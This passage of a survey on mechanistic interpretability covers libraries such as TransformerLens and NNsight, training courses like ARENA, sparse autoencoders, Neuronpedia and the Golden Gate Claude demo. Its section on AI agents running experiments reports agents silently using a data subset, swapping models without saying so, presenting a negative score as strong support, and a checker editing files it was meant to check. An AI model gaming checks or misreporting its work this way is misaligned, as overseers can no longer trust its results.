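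They supported this account with evidence beyond a heat map. They developed path patching, which replaces only the signal that travels from one head to a chosen target, to show how the heads connect. They also tested the name movers' copying by calculating each one's output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. They then checked whether the circuit could do the task alone, whether it left anything out and whether it included anything unnecessary. It did better than a simpler circuit but failed the hardest of these tests, and other researchers have since re-examined it. The account covers only attention. Removing any single MLP after the first did little damage, but removing all of them together left the model unable to do the task.

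Nanda's notebook recovers the outline of this circuit with eight prompts and fairly generic code, though it misses the backup heads at first. Nanda describes it as a speed run that skimps on rigour and admits to "cheating somewhat", since the answer was known in advance. The notebook therefore shows how quickly someone can rediscover a published circuit with the library. A newcomer who runs the same code on an unfamiliar task will get a heat map just as quickly, but will have no published result to check it against.

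People did use it for other tasks. In a post on the blog of EleutherAI, an open research group, one user described training GPT-2 to write only negative film reviews and adapting Nanda's notebook to compare the model before and after training. The user wrote the post to illustrate the process and did not dwell on specific findings.

### Rebuilding the model or wrapping it

In its first two major versions, TransformerLens loaded a model's published weights into its own implementation of a transformer instead of running the original model. Layers and heads had the same names in every supported model, so researchers could write an experiment once and run it on any of them. But someone had to write code for each new architecture, and the library fell behind. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families when it came out.

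A rebuilt model may also differ slightly from the original. Mixtral, for instance, sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, called experts. A small rounding difference can change which expert handles a token, and the error then grows. According to TransformerLens' *Special Cases*, the logit errors in a half-precision test of Mixtral had a standard deviation of about 0.002. Errors of that size hardly matter when the logits of two answers differ by 3.5, but they could when the answers are nearly tied. By default, TransformerLens also rearranged the weights to simplify the mathematics. This left the model's predictions unchanged but changed its activations, so two researchers can load the same model with different software and correctly report different numbers for the same layer.

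NNsight, described in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), wraps the original model and leaves it in place. The user writes ordinary PyTorch commands inside a marked block of code. NNsight records them as a graph of operations, called an intervention graph, instead of running them immediately, and merges the graph with the model's own computation when the block ends. In the paper's example, setting three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to a high value reverses the meaning of the output, so the model produces "lie" instead of "truth". This takes three lines of code with NNsight and six with PyTorch's hooks.

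Because the experiment is now a self-contained description, the user can add `remote=True` to run it on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). This service, funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps large open models loaded and lets many researchers share each copy. Its main benefit is that users don't have to load the models themselves. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, more than most university groups can put together. In the team's measurements, patching experiments on models of about 3 billion parameters or more ran faster remotely than on the team's own hardware.

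Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, which accepts arbitrary code from its users. They argue that sharing a model that way is unsafe and that each Garçon user therefore needs a separate copy. But Elhage and colleagues wrote that several users could share a Garçon server. That may be fine within one company, where users trust each other, but a public service can't rely on that trust.

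Researchers have little reason to choose between libraries based on speed for models they can run themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four libraries on 32 indirect-object sentences. Patching took about the same time in all four on the two larger models, which had around 8 billion parameters. TransformerLens took roughly three times as long to load a model, probably because it converts the model to its own format.

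The same team examined which models researchers were studying, using 184 papers from an existing review of the field. They noted the largest open model in each paper and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 per cent. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40 per cent, even though more capable open models had come out by then. The team suspected that engineering and infrastructure were part of the reason.

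They were building a service to solve that problem, and their figure doesn't distinguish researchers who wanted a larger model from those who preferred a small one. Nanda had been telling newcomers that small models were enough. The team also had to estimate some of the MMLU scores from similar models, and the sample stops in 2024. But small models were still in use two years later. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* studies GPT-2 small. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on six published circuits in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, and five of them came from GPT-2 or the similarly small Pythia-160M.

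NDIF can't give researchers access to the internals of the most capable models either. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle connect their models to it without revealing the weights, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues could only encourage them to do so.

### Attempts to have both

The drawback of wrapping the original model is that experiments then depend on its code, which differs between models and changes over time. Most researchers download open models through Hugging Face, where the same part has different names in different models. GPT-2's layers are at `transformer.h` and Llama's at `model.layers`, so an experiment written for one fails on the other. From version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned a plain tensor where they had previously returned a tuple (a short list with the tensor as its first item). Code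 that took the first item would now get only the values for the first prompt in the batch, and could keep running without an error message.

Dumas (2025) reports that this Hugging Face change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Dumas's library, nnterp, is a thin layer on top of NNsight that gives the parts of more than 50 model variants the same names but still runs the original model code. Whenever a user loads a model, nnterp also checks that the tensors have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to one and that an intervention changes the output. These checks detected the Hugging Face change on the day it appeared. Dumas describes them as sanity checks, and subtler bugs may get through. Access to attention weights is especially fragile because it depends on variable names inside someone else's code.

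TransformerLens has since stopped recommending its own implementation for loading models. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls the old design beautiful in theory but says that adding models was the project's biggest difficulty. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the Hugging Face model and attaches hook points to it through an adapter. Each architecture still needs an adapter, but writing one takes far less work than rebuilding the model, and the developers test the adapted model's outputs against the original's. The release supported 48 architectures.

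Version 3.0 of TransformerLens no longer rearranges the weights by default, so code from older tutorials can give different activations than it did before. The migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour and recommends a compatibility command for analyses that need the old form, such as measuring how much each head contributes to a logit. Old hook names still work for now, but the next major version will remove the original loading command, and many older notebooks will then need editing.

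*Murano* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, adds another layer on top of nnterp and NNsight. It divides an experiment into steps such as recording, patching and scoring. Each step declares its inputs and outputs, and Murano checks that the inputs exist before running it. This is meant to spare researchers from converting one library's output into another's input, which is tedious and easy to get wrong. The group's core code for patching every head on the indirect-object task takes 17 statements in Murano, compared with 35 written directly in NNsight.

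In that experiment, the three name movers and two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had identified showed the strongest effects, in the expected directions. Patching the signal from the S-inhibition heads reduced the logit difference through two of the name movers, as expected, but raised it slightly through the third. Replacing the outputs of all three name movers with their averages barely changed the logit difference, which went from 3.484 to 3.520. The backup heads are a plausible explanation, but anyone who ran only this ablation might conclude that the name movers do nothing. A shared pipeline makes it easier for others to rerun such a test, but it doesn't affect which tests people choose to run. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether Murano saves users time, prevents errors or makes studies more reproducible.

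### How widely people use the libraries

The TransformerLens project now advertises that users can load more than 9,000 models in over 50 families, but this doesn't show how many have been studied. Its research gallery gives a better, though limited, idea of how the library is used. The gallery lists eight projects, all from 2023, and Nanda is an author of five. The other three include an influential method for finding circuits automatically and the tuned lens, an improved version of the logit lens, so other groups were using the library within a year or so.

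Other software builds on NNsight, including nnterp, Murano and Interpreto. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) present Interpreto as a general explanation library for language models. The library uses NNsight to extract activations and adds tools for finding and labelling concepts in them.

Software that much work depends on can have very few maintainers. Bryce Meyer designed most of the new TransformerLens. A funding request on Manifund, a website for small grants, listed $10,000 for Meyer while the new loading system was still a proof of concept. Meyer later had to step back. Larson, a software engineer who had followed the project since the previous summer, took over as primary maintainer in February 2026 and finished the release.

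### When an AI agent runs the experiment

These libraries are all meant to save researchers from writing and debugging code, which AI agents can increasingly do for them. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model since surpassed by much stronger ones, a set of TransformerLens tools that included the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns. They told it which components belonged to each of the six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component did. The agent chose its own experiments, wrote its own prompts and made 6,382 tool calls in total, about 14 per component.

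The agent's explanations agreed fairly well with those of the human researchers. The same model also agreed fairly well with them when it received a single fixed batch of results and had to answer immediately, so designing its own experiments had helped the agent little. Haklay and colleagues found signs that it had memorised at least one of the circuits, and it could guess others from superficial cues. Memorisation is a particular risk with the indirect-object circuit, which appears in so many papers and tutorials. The published answers were not always a reliable standard either. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous token head", but on 150 ordinary text samples it attended most strongly to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time.

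This agent could only call functions that people had already written. Agents that write their own code can go wrong in more ways. *The Story is Not the Science* covers 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and 10 by humans, and reports at least one reproducibility failure in more than 90 per cent of them. This figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because the checklist also penalised needless repetition in the code. Many of the other failures were missing packages or tensors of the wrong shape, which agents often noticed and fixed as they worked.

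The more serious problems produced no error message. One agent was supposed to evaluate its circuit on a whole dataset but used only the first 20 examples, without saying so. It reported a correlation of 0.66, and the full dataset gave 0.72. Another agent's code switched to GPT-2 Medium whenever the intended model failed to load. An agent replicating the indirect-object circuit reported a score of −4.2 per cent as strong support. Its code divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's, so the negative sign means the circuit on its own slightly preferred the wrong name. Humans made comparable mistakes. One of their repositories had no code for two of the experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open.

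Human experts needed 2.2 hours on average to check one of these projects, and often more than three hours for those written by people. If an agent can produce the first plot in minutes, checking becomes the slow part, and tests that run automatically matter more than short, pleasant syntax. An automated checker typically needed less than half an hour for an agent's project and about an hour for one written by people. It found 51 problems that the experts had missed, but overlooked 20 that they caught. In early trials, it also sometimes edited the files it was supposed to be checking.

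Larson plans to add a tool to TransformerLens that has Claude draft adapters for new architectures. This is a sensible task to give Claude because the developers can check an adapter by running it and the original model on the same text and comparing the outputs. No similar reference exists for checking a claim about what an attention head does.

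## Notebooks, courses and lists of open problems

Most newcomers start by reproducing known results on a small model, so they can check their work against published answers. They move on to unanswered questions only later. Free material makes reproducing results fairly easy, but working on unanswered questions is much harder to teach.

### Starting with a notebook

The quickest way to start is with a notebook on Google Colab, which runs the code on Google's processors, so the reader has nothing to install. TransformerLens offers its indirect-object notebook on Colab. Readers can run every cell, interact with the graphs, change the prompts and look up unfamiliar terms in Nanda's glossary.

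Nanda produced much of this early teaching material between jobs. At the time of an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda was doing independent research and making resources for newcomers, and was about to join DeepMind. The resources included a getting-started guide, videos and a partly completed notebook in which the learner writes the code for GPT-2 piece by piece, with a test for each piece.

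Anthropic had already published some exercises that need only pencil and paper. In one from Transformer Circuits, the learner writes out the weights of two attention heads by hand. The first head copies four numbers from the previous token's vector. The second copies three more, plus one from two tokens back, which it can reach because the first head has already moved that number forward one place. Together, the heads use seven-eighths of their capacity to copy from the previous token and one-eighth to copy from two tokens back. The learner sees that a head can have more than one job, which is easy to forget when a diagram gives each head one label.

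Working through such material takes hours. In *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, Wang describes spending about eight hours on one exercise, mostly on the ARENA course's notes and helper functions. In *Induction heads*, Patel describes reproducing the same published finding from scratch in about 300 lines of code. Patel announced that the program had recovered all five of GPT-2 small's known induction heads, but realised two hours later that the scoring formula was off by one.

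An error that small can change what the program detects. In Nanda's test with 50 repeated random tokens, an induction head attends 49 places back, but a head that attends 50 places back detects duplicates, because it attends to the earlier copy of the current token. Patel's first result matched the published one, which may be why the bug was easy to miss.

### Two hundred open problems

Learners who have finished the notebooks can find problems to work on in "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", a series of posts that Nanda began in late 2022, mainly for people new to the field. Nanda graded the problems from A, for those a beginner might solve in a few days to two weeks, to D, for ambitious ideas that still needed scoping. One A problem was to check whether the indirect-object circuit also appears in another family of models, which takes little more than rerunning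 Redwood's code. Another was to train a tiny transformer to sort lists and find out how it does so. One problem graded C was to work out how GPT models remember phone numbers.

Nanda promoted the list in a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, and told the audience that it was "in part an ad". Jay Bailey, a reader who wanted to sort the problems by difficulty, put them into a table and announced it in *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*. Bailey added columns for finished work and work in progress so that people could find collaborators and avoid repeating each other's work.

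The *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* is a rough record of what people did with the list. By 2025, about 20 of its first 98 problems had an entry for existing work. More than half of those entries concerned small networks trained on algorithmic tasks such as sorting. Five of the seven beginner problems in that group had an entry, while none of the 23 problems about toy language models did. These counts are imprecise because a blank may only mean that nobody told Bailey about the work, and an entry can be anything from a student's partial solution to a full paper. Still, it makes sense that beginners chose tasks with an exact definition and a network small enough to study completely, though a network trained only to sort lists may have little in common with a large language model.

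The entries for one problem, how models continue sequences such as "1 2 3 4" or the days of the week, come from three stages of a newcomer's progress: a preliminary hackathon project, a forum post on how GPT-2 small handles time, and a paper that extended the post's findings. The hackathon team may have had no connection to the post or the paper.

The list aged quickly. In July 2024, Nanda added a warning that it was no longer a reliable source of problems and that it left out sparse autoencoders, then one of the more interesting areas. Fourteen months later, in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda (2025) described incremental work on sparse autoencoders as a fad that was nearly over, and criticized some of Nanda's own papers on the same grounds. A newcomer who took up sparse autoencoders after the 2024 warning could easily have been finishing a project when the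 2025 piece appeared. The later list by Sharkey and colleagues depends less on one person's taste, because it has more than two dozen authors, including Nanda, from companies, universities and non-profits.

### An ARENA exercise from start to finish

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) runs a five-week course in London and puts its exercises online for anyone to use. *How ARENA course material gets made*, by one of the main writers of the exercises, describes the method. The writer starts from an existing notebook or paper, reproduces the main results, often in one intense weekend, and then turns parts of the working code into exercises. Anything the writer got stuck on is likely to become a hint. The exercises on the indirect-object task are based on Nanda's TransformerLens notebook and the original paper.

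In one exercise from that set, the learner writes a function to compute the logit difference between the two names. The function receives the logits for every prompt, token position and vocabulary entry, and a table with two token IDs for each prompt, the right name first. It has to find the two names' logits at the last position and subtract the second from the first, then return either one difference per prompt or the average across all prompts.

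The accompanying test runs the function on random logits for four prompts of five tokens each, with a vocabulary of six tokens and randomly chosen answers. It then does the same calculation with its own code and compares the results. A function that reads the wrong position or subtracts in the wrong order will almost certainly fail, because random numbers rarely match by chance.

This test doesn't run a language model, so it can't detect mistakes in how the learner uses the function afterwards. A learner who puts the wrong name first in the table will get a result with its sign reversed. GPT-2 has different tokens for a word with and without a space before it, and a learner who looks up the wrong one will get a plausible number for a token that the model was unlikely to produce. The test also doesn't show whether the logit difference is a good measure.

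The learner then uses the function to score patching experiments, first on whole activations and then with path patching, starting with the simplest case, the path from one component to the model's final output. By the end, the learner can reproduce a bar chart from the paper's check for unnecessary heads. Comparing the learner's chart with the original is a good way to check the code but a poor way to assess judgement, because other people have already chosen the task, prompts, measure and order of experiments.

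The writer also tries to end each section with a satisfying plot or model output, which suits some topics better than others. The writer decided against a set on causal tracing, a technique for testing which parts of a model matter, partly because it was no longer an active research area and partly because it required rigour and careful execution but contained few new ideas, so students would not find it satisfying. Favouring satisfying material is a sensible way to keep people going through a difficult week, but it gives learners less practice at careful execution, which is a large part of research.

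### What ARENA's surveys show

ARENA surveys its participants before the first day and again on the last day. The reports on its three most recent courses, the sixth, seventh and eighth, show similar results. The ratings are averages out of 10.

| Course | Applications | Participants | Interpretability skill, before and after | Confidence in identifying circuits | Estimated weeks to learn the interpretability material alone |
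|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (September–October 2025) | about 280 | 27 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 4.2 → 7.9 | 3.5 |
| 7.0 (January–February 2026) | about 370 | 29 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 4.2 → 8.7 | 3.2 |
| 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 571 | 26 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 4.3 → 7.9 | 2.4 |

Interpretability takes up only one week of the course. The other weeks are spent on neural network basics, reinforcement learning, language model evaluation and a final project. Participants in the eighth run of the course estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the full content alone, compared with four weeks of teaching. For interpretability, they estimated 2.4 weeks instead of one.

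The estimates for interpretability might have fallen because AI assistants have made self-study faster. Nanda thought that better models explained much of the improvement in how well Nanda's mentees programmed. But some participants in the eighth course reported that they and others got only about halfway through the week's material. We would expect lower estimates if participants were counting only the time needed to learn that half.

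Courses may help people more by getting them through the material than by saving them time. One participant told ARENA that the course had mattered because it gave the studying structure and made it happen at all. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), which taught parts of the same curriculum on Saturdays in Australia, asked its 19 graduates how likely they would have been to finish the material alone. Their average answer was 41.8 per cent, and nine put it at 30 per cent or lower. These graduates had chosen to join a course, so they probably found self-study harder than most users of the free notebooks do.

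The ratings are difficult to interpret. ARENA says they could understate what people learned, because participants discover during the course how little they knew at the start. In the two later surveys, it therefore asked participants whether their first ratings had been accurate, though this check relies on the same people's judgement as the ratings do. In the seventh course, roughly equal numbers said they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves or got it about right. In the eighth, most said they had been accurate, a sizeable minority thought they had underestimated themselves, and two thought they had overestimated themselves.

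The ratings could also overstate what people learned. A participant who has just rebuilt a known circuit with hints, tests and a teaching assistant nearby has good reason to feel more confident about finding circuits, but a rating of 7.9 doesn't show how often that person would be right about an unknown one. Nanda warns in his guide that novices often grow confident in their ideas well before they learn not to be confident in bad ones.

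Jobs are a weak measure too. Six of the 26 people who finished the eighth course had confirmed full-time positions in AI safety, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which ARENA attributes directly to the participants' time there. ARENA also chooses people partly for how likely they are to go into AI safety, so many would probably have found such work without it. Employers hire for programming ability, reliability and contacts as well as research skill, so a job offer doesn't show whether an alumnus's claims about a model are true.

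A fair comparison would follow people who narrowly missed a place as well as those who got one. ARENA turned down more than 500 applicants in its latest round, so there are plenty to follow. Researchers could also give both groups a model with a known but hidden mechanism and count the false claims each group makes about it.

### From exercises to a first paper

Nanda's 2025 guide mostly covers the stage after the exercises. Nanda recommends spending no more than a month on the basics, which include writing a simple transformer and learning activation patching. Nanda also suggests an exercise in building a "happiness" direction for GPT-2 small. The learner has a language model write 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, subtracts GPT-2 small's average activation on the sad prompts from its average on the happy ones, and adds the difference to the residual stream while GPT-2 small generates text. A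 second language model then rates whether the results sound happier.

The learner should then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. Longer projects should come only after that, in sprints of a week or two, and the learner should drop the project at the end of each sprint unless it looks truly promising. Nanda thinks it is a mistake to spend months reading papers before writing any code.

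In the guide, Nanda gives learners two kinds of advice that are hard to follow together. They should work fast, ideally making a new plot every few minutes, and publish what they find, because public work is their best credential. They should also assume that "the default state of the world is that your research is false" and try hard to disprove their own ideas. Nanda recommends exploring quickly first and testing sceptically afterwards, and says that a careful negative result is more impressive than a poorly supported positive one. That may be true for Nanda as a mentor, but a beginner who doesn't know who will read their application may still feel safer with a positive result.

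Nanda's ambitions for the field have also changed. The 2022 problems were largely about reverse engineering, but Nanda now considers a complete reverse engineering of a model basically doomed, because models have a very long tail of minor heuristics that people can't understand, alongside some high-level structure that they can. Nanda steers newcomers towards subjects such as models deliberately trained to have a hidden goal and models that reason at length before answering. ARENA has moved in the same direction. For its eighth course, it added exercises on linear probes and attribution graphs, and a chapter on alignment science, which covers subjects such as how training on a narrow bad behaviour can make a model misbehave more widely.

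Hackathons and short group projects let people try research for the first time without a full-time commitment. EleutherAI held its first Summer of Open AI Research in August 2025, after people with no research experience had been joining its chat server and offering to help. EleutherAI had no budget for the program. It expected about 100 applications, received more than 500, and accepted 142 people for 12 projects. Two projects stopped after the first week, and 99 participants were still active at the end.

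The programme produced at least four workshop papers, and most of the participants who worked on them had never published before. The papers are better evidence than a survey because other people can read and check them. But they provide little evidence about interpretability, since three are about piano music, audio compression and how vision-language models handle space. Only the fourth, on an interpretable safeguard against hallucination, is close to the field.

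One physicist on the summer programme went on to MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, and thought the summer was what made the application look strong. MATS participants typically work full time for several months, meet an experienced researcher each week and write a paper. According to TARA, MATS had supported more than 450 researchers in three and a half years. Nanda, who mentors there, reports that people new to interpretability can often publish at a top conference within a few months.

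Nanda chooses these people from a large pool and then supervises them, so their success doesn't show what an average newcomer could do after the same tutorials. Publication doesn't prove that work is good, either. The same guide describes conference review as noisy and warns beginners that many papers are misleading or false.

### Who got in and who didn't

Courses built on free material still rejected most applicants. ARENA's eighth course started with 27 participants, about one for every 21 applications, and one of them left partway through. Applicants had to pass a coding test and an interview. ARENA advertises mainly where people already know about AI safety, and it describes itself as not truly entry-level.

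Of the 26 participants who finished the course, 12 had or were working towards a doctorate, eight a master's degree and six a bachelor's. Their subjects included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Eight were already doing AI safety work or a fellowship, so not all were newcomers. Only four had worked as software engineers for more than a year, compared with seven of the 29 in the previous course.

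Seven of the 26 participants were women, compared with ten of 29 and six of 27 in the two earlier courses. The share of women therefore ranged from 22 to 34 per cent, with no steady trend. Participants in the eighth course came from the UK, the EU, the US, Canada, India and Argentina. The sixth course was more varied, with participants aged 18 to 53 from countries including Kenya, the Philippines, South Korea and Israel. Each course had fewer than 30 people, so a few individuals can change any of these figures considerably.

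ARENA houses its participants and provides meals, which helps people who couldn't otherwise afford five weeks in London, but they still need to have the five weeks free. Personal circumstances kept eight of the 35 people selected for the eighth course from attending, and nine of the 34 selected for the seventh dropped out for similar reasons. Others presumably never applied because they had a job, children or caring duties.

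TARA was aimed at those people. It ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025, with 14 full Saturdays and about three and a half hours of study between sessions. It chose 21 of 46 applicants without an interview, and 19 finished. Each participant paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back after completing the course. With free venues and volunteer organisers, the programme cost about 900 Australian dollars per participant, and TARA estimated that one more student would have added only about 380 dollars.

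TARA's cheaper format had drawbacks. The full ARENA curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at this pace, so TARA left out reinforcement learning. Some participants felt held back when paired with people of very different ability, and one lost interest in an AI safety career because the material was so difficult. After the course, one graduate accepted a place on a research programme and three found part-time AI safety work through their projects. Both cities are large and have an AI safety community, so the format would be harder to copy in a small town.

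None of these programmes has found an easy way to provide mentors. A test can show a learner that a function is wrong, and an AI assistant can often explain why, but noticing that a project is no longer worthwhile takes an experienced researcher. Nanda was surprised by how much even a weekly meeting helped. Such researchers are few, and Nanda already receives more requests by email than one person could take on, many of them not very effective. Nanda suggests looking for collaborators at the same level, who are much easier to find, but two beginners may well have the same blind spots.

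In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda attributed rising quickly in the field mostly to luck, particularly the luck of joining when it was tiny. In a small, fast-growing field, a newcomer can very quickly become one of the most experienced people. People starting in 2026 have far better teaching material than Nanda had, but far more competition for a mentor's time.

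## Websites for browsing features and tracing circuits

Even a Colab notebook requires the learner to run code. Some websites remove that step by displaying precomputed results, so a visitor can look up one part of a model in seconds and send a colleague the link. But visitors see only what the site's makers chose to display, usually a few strong examples and a short label, which can make that part of the model look much simpler than it is.

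### OpenAI Microscope

In April 2020, a month after *Zoom In* appeared, OpenAI released a website called Microscope. It had a page for every neuron in the main layers of eight or nine image classifiers (the announcement gives both numbers). According to InfoQ (2020), visitors could see feature visualisations, the photographs that activated a neuron most strongly, and plots of its response to families of artificial images.

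OpenAI wanted readers to be able to check claims about particular neurons. In its example, a researcher might suggest that the car detector in InceptionV1, neuron 4c:447, combines a wheel detector, 4b:373, with a window detector, 4b:237. Readers could follow a link to each neuron and see whether it responded to the right kind of image, although the claim also depends on the weights between the neurons. The links also showed which of five versions of InceptionV1 the researcher meant.

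Anyone could already make these images with open code, but making them for every neuron could take hundreds of GPU hours. Microscope cut the time to look up a neuron from minutes to seconds. OpenAI said this speed had been essential to finding unexpected features, such as neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture.

### How a feature gets its own page

A page for each neuron is less useful for a language model, because so many of its neurons are polysemantic. In 2023, Anthropic and a separate group of independent researchers showed that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could find directions that were easier to interpret than neurons, and most websites for language models now display these directions instead. Researchers train an SAE on activations from a model whose weights stay fixed.

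McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, set out the arithmetic. An SAE takes an activation vector x and computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which turns x into a much longer list, f. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, turns 2,304 numbers into about 16,000. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The second line is the decoder, which uses the few that remain to compute x̂, an approximation of x. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space, and x̂ is the sum of those directions, weighted by the entries of f, plus a constant. Websites usually call each direction a feature. McDougall and colleagues prefer "latent", because a direction an SAE learns may not match any concept the model uses.

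Training adjusts the SAE's weights to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty λ times the number of active features (the non-zero entries in f). Making one more feature active lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. For Gemma Scope 2, the team mostly used a variant that penalises deviation from a target number of active features. The SAEs the team recommends to most users have about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active on a typical token.

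This loss does not reward features for making sense to people or for affecting the model's output. Researchers hope sparsity will produce both, but they have to check afterwards. One check is to replace x with x̂ while the model runs and measure how much worse its predictions become. McDougall and colleagues write that the field still has no agreed way to measure the quality of an SAE or its features.

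The next job is to make a feature dashboard, a page of evidence about one feature. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model and the encoder, and record how strongly each feature responds to each token.
2. Sort the passages by the strength of the response, divide them into bands, and pick a random sample from each band. Readers usually learn most from the top band.
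3. Find the output tokens that the feature raises or lowers most, which amounts to applying the logit lens to the feature's own direction.

People can't write labels for millions of features, so language models do it. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the software developer Willison describes an early case in which OpenAI had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2. One of Neuronpedia's methods, *np_max-act-logits*, imitates Anthropic's. It gives the labelling model the 24 tokens around each of the feature's peaks, the token at the peak and the ten output tokens that the feature raises most. The labelling model isn't given the feature's weaker responses, so the label summarises only the strongest ones.

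McDougall and colleagues score feature labels with a sorting task. A language model gets a feature's label and a shuffled list of passages, and has to pick the passages that activate the feature. Features that activate rarely tended to score slightly better than common ones.

A vague label can still score well on this task if the other passages are very different. For example, the label "code" would be enough to pick out a feature for Python loops if the other passages were news and fiction. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) found that standard labelling methods gave vague descriptions for a model trained only on Python, such as "snippets of code", which could apply to almost any feature in that model. They wrote a labelling method for Python and got "for loop and its iterable" instead. Even a precise label with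 a high score describes only when a feature activates, and the feature may affect the output in a way the label doesn't suggest.

### Neuronpedia, SAELens and Gemma Scope

The largest public collection of these dashboards is Neuronpedia, a free website created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. According to Lin (2025) in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, it began in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Lin then turned the labelling into a game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. People outside the field had made a real contribution, but only to one narrow research question. In early 2024, Lin dropped the game and began hosting other researchers' SAEs.

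By March 2025, Neuronpedia covered 11 models and offered 4 terabytes of data. It held more than 50 million explanations, about 5,000 times as many as players had written, so people can have checked only a tiny fraction of them. In October 2026, the site listed about 40 models and more than 5 terabytes of data, and visitors could search 50 million features by label or by entering their own text. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million MLP neurons from 10 models and more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models. The site's newer tools include natural language autoencoders, an Anthropic method that translates activations into English sentences.

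These figures measure stored data, and the site doesn't publish comparable figures for visitors or their activity. Its list of releases is better evidence of use by researchers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, EleutherAI and Fudan University have supplied material. People from other fields also build on the site. For example, Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, wrote a tool that uses a method from systems biology to search the site's circuit diagrams for recurring patterns.

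Anyone who wants to compute something the site doesn't display can use Decode Research's *SAELens*, a library that can load a published SAE in a few lines of Python. Its `encode` command turns activations into features, and `decode` turns features back into activations. SAELens works with activations from TransformerLens, NNsight or ordinary PyTorch hooks, and has Colab tutorials on analysing and training SAEs. A recent addition is a benchmark with about 16,000 artificial features. Because the true features are known, researchers can measure how many of them an SAE recovers, which isn't possible with a real language model.

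Most newcomers can't afford to train a full set of SAEs, so they depend on published ones. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models in 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 in December 2025. The second release covers every layer of the base and chat versions of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying that it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to make it. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team had by then deprioritized fundamental SAE research but hoped SAEs would still be useful to others.

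Commercial tools can disappear when a company's plans change. In February 2026, Goodfire announced in a notice on *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* that it had deprecated its SAE demo and programming interface. Neuronpedia is less likely to disappear because its code and data are open, so another group could host a copy.

### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic ran the best-known public demonstration of a feature. For 24 hours, anyone could chat with a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers had amplified a feature that normally responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) explains that the feature came from a middle layer and that the researchers clamped it, which means they held it at a chosen value whatever the input.

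Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when users asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison, in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican, and the model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

This was good evidence that the feature can affect the model's output, because Anthropic had neither retrained the model nor added instructions about the bridge to the prompt. It also let many people try an intervention on a model's activations for the first time, without needing to know what a residual stream was.

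Users could easily draw stronger conclusions than the demo supported. The model's statement that it looked like the bridge doesn't show that it had come to believe it was one, because a change that makes the bridge likely to appear in almost any answer will also make it appear in answers about the model. One striking feature also doesn't show that every feature cleanly controls one idea. For example, *Changing How an AI Thinks, From the Inside*, by a newcomer who blogs as liamobuilds, explains SAEs as unzipping a neuron into features that each represent one unique concept, and describes the demo as a shift in Claude's worldview.

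Anthropic probably encouraged such readings by calling the intervention "a precise, surgical change". The phrase accurately describes where the researchers intervened, but it could also suggest that the effects were precise. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested how precise the effects were for 29 features related to social bias and politics. Steering strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's score on a general-knowledge exam, but stronger steering lowered it sharply.

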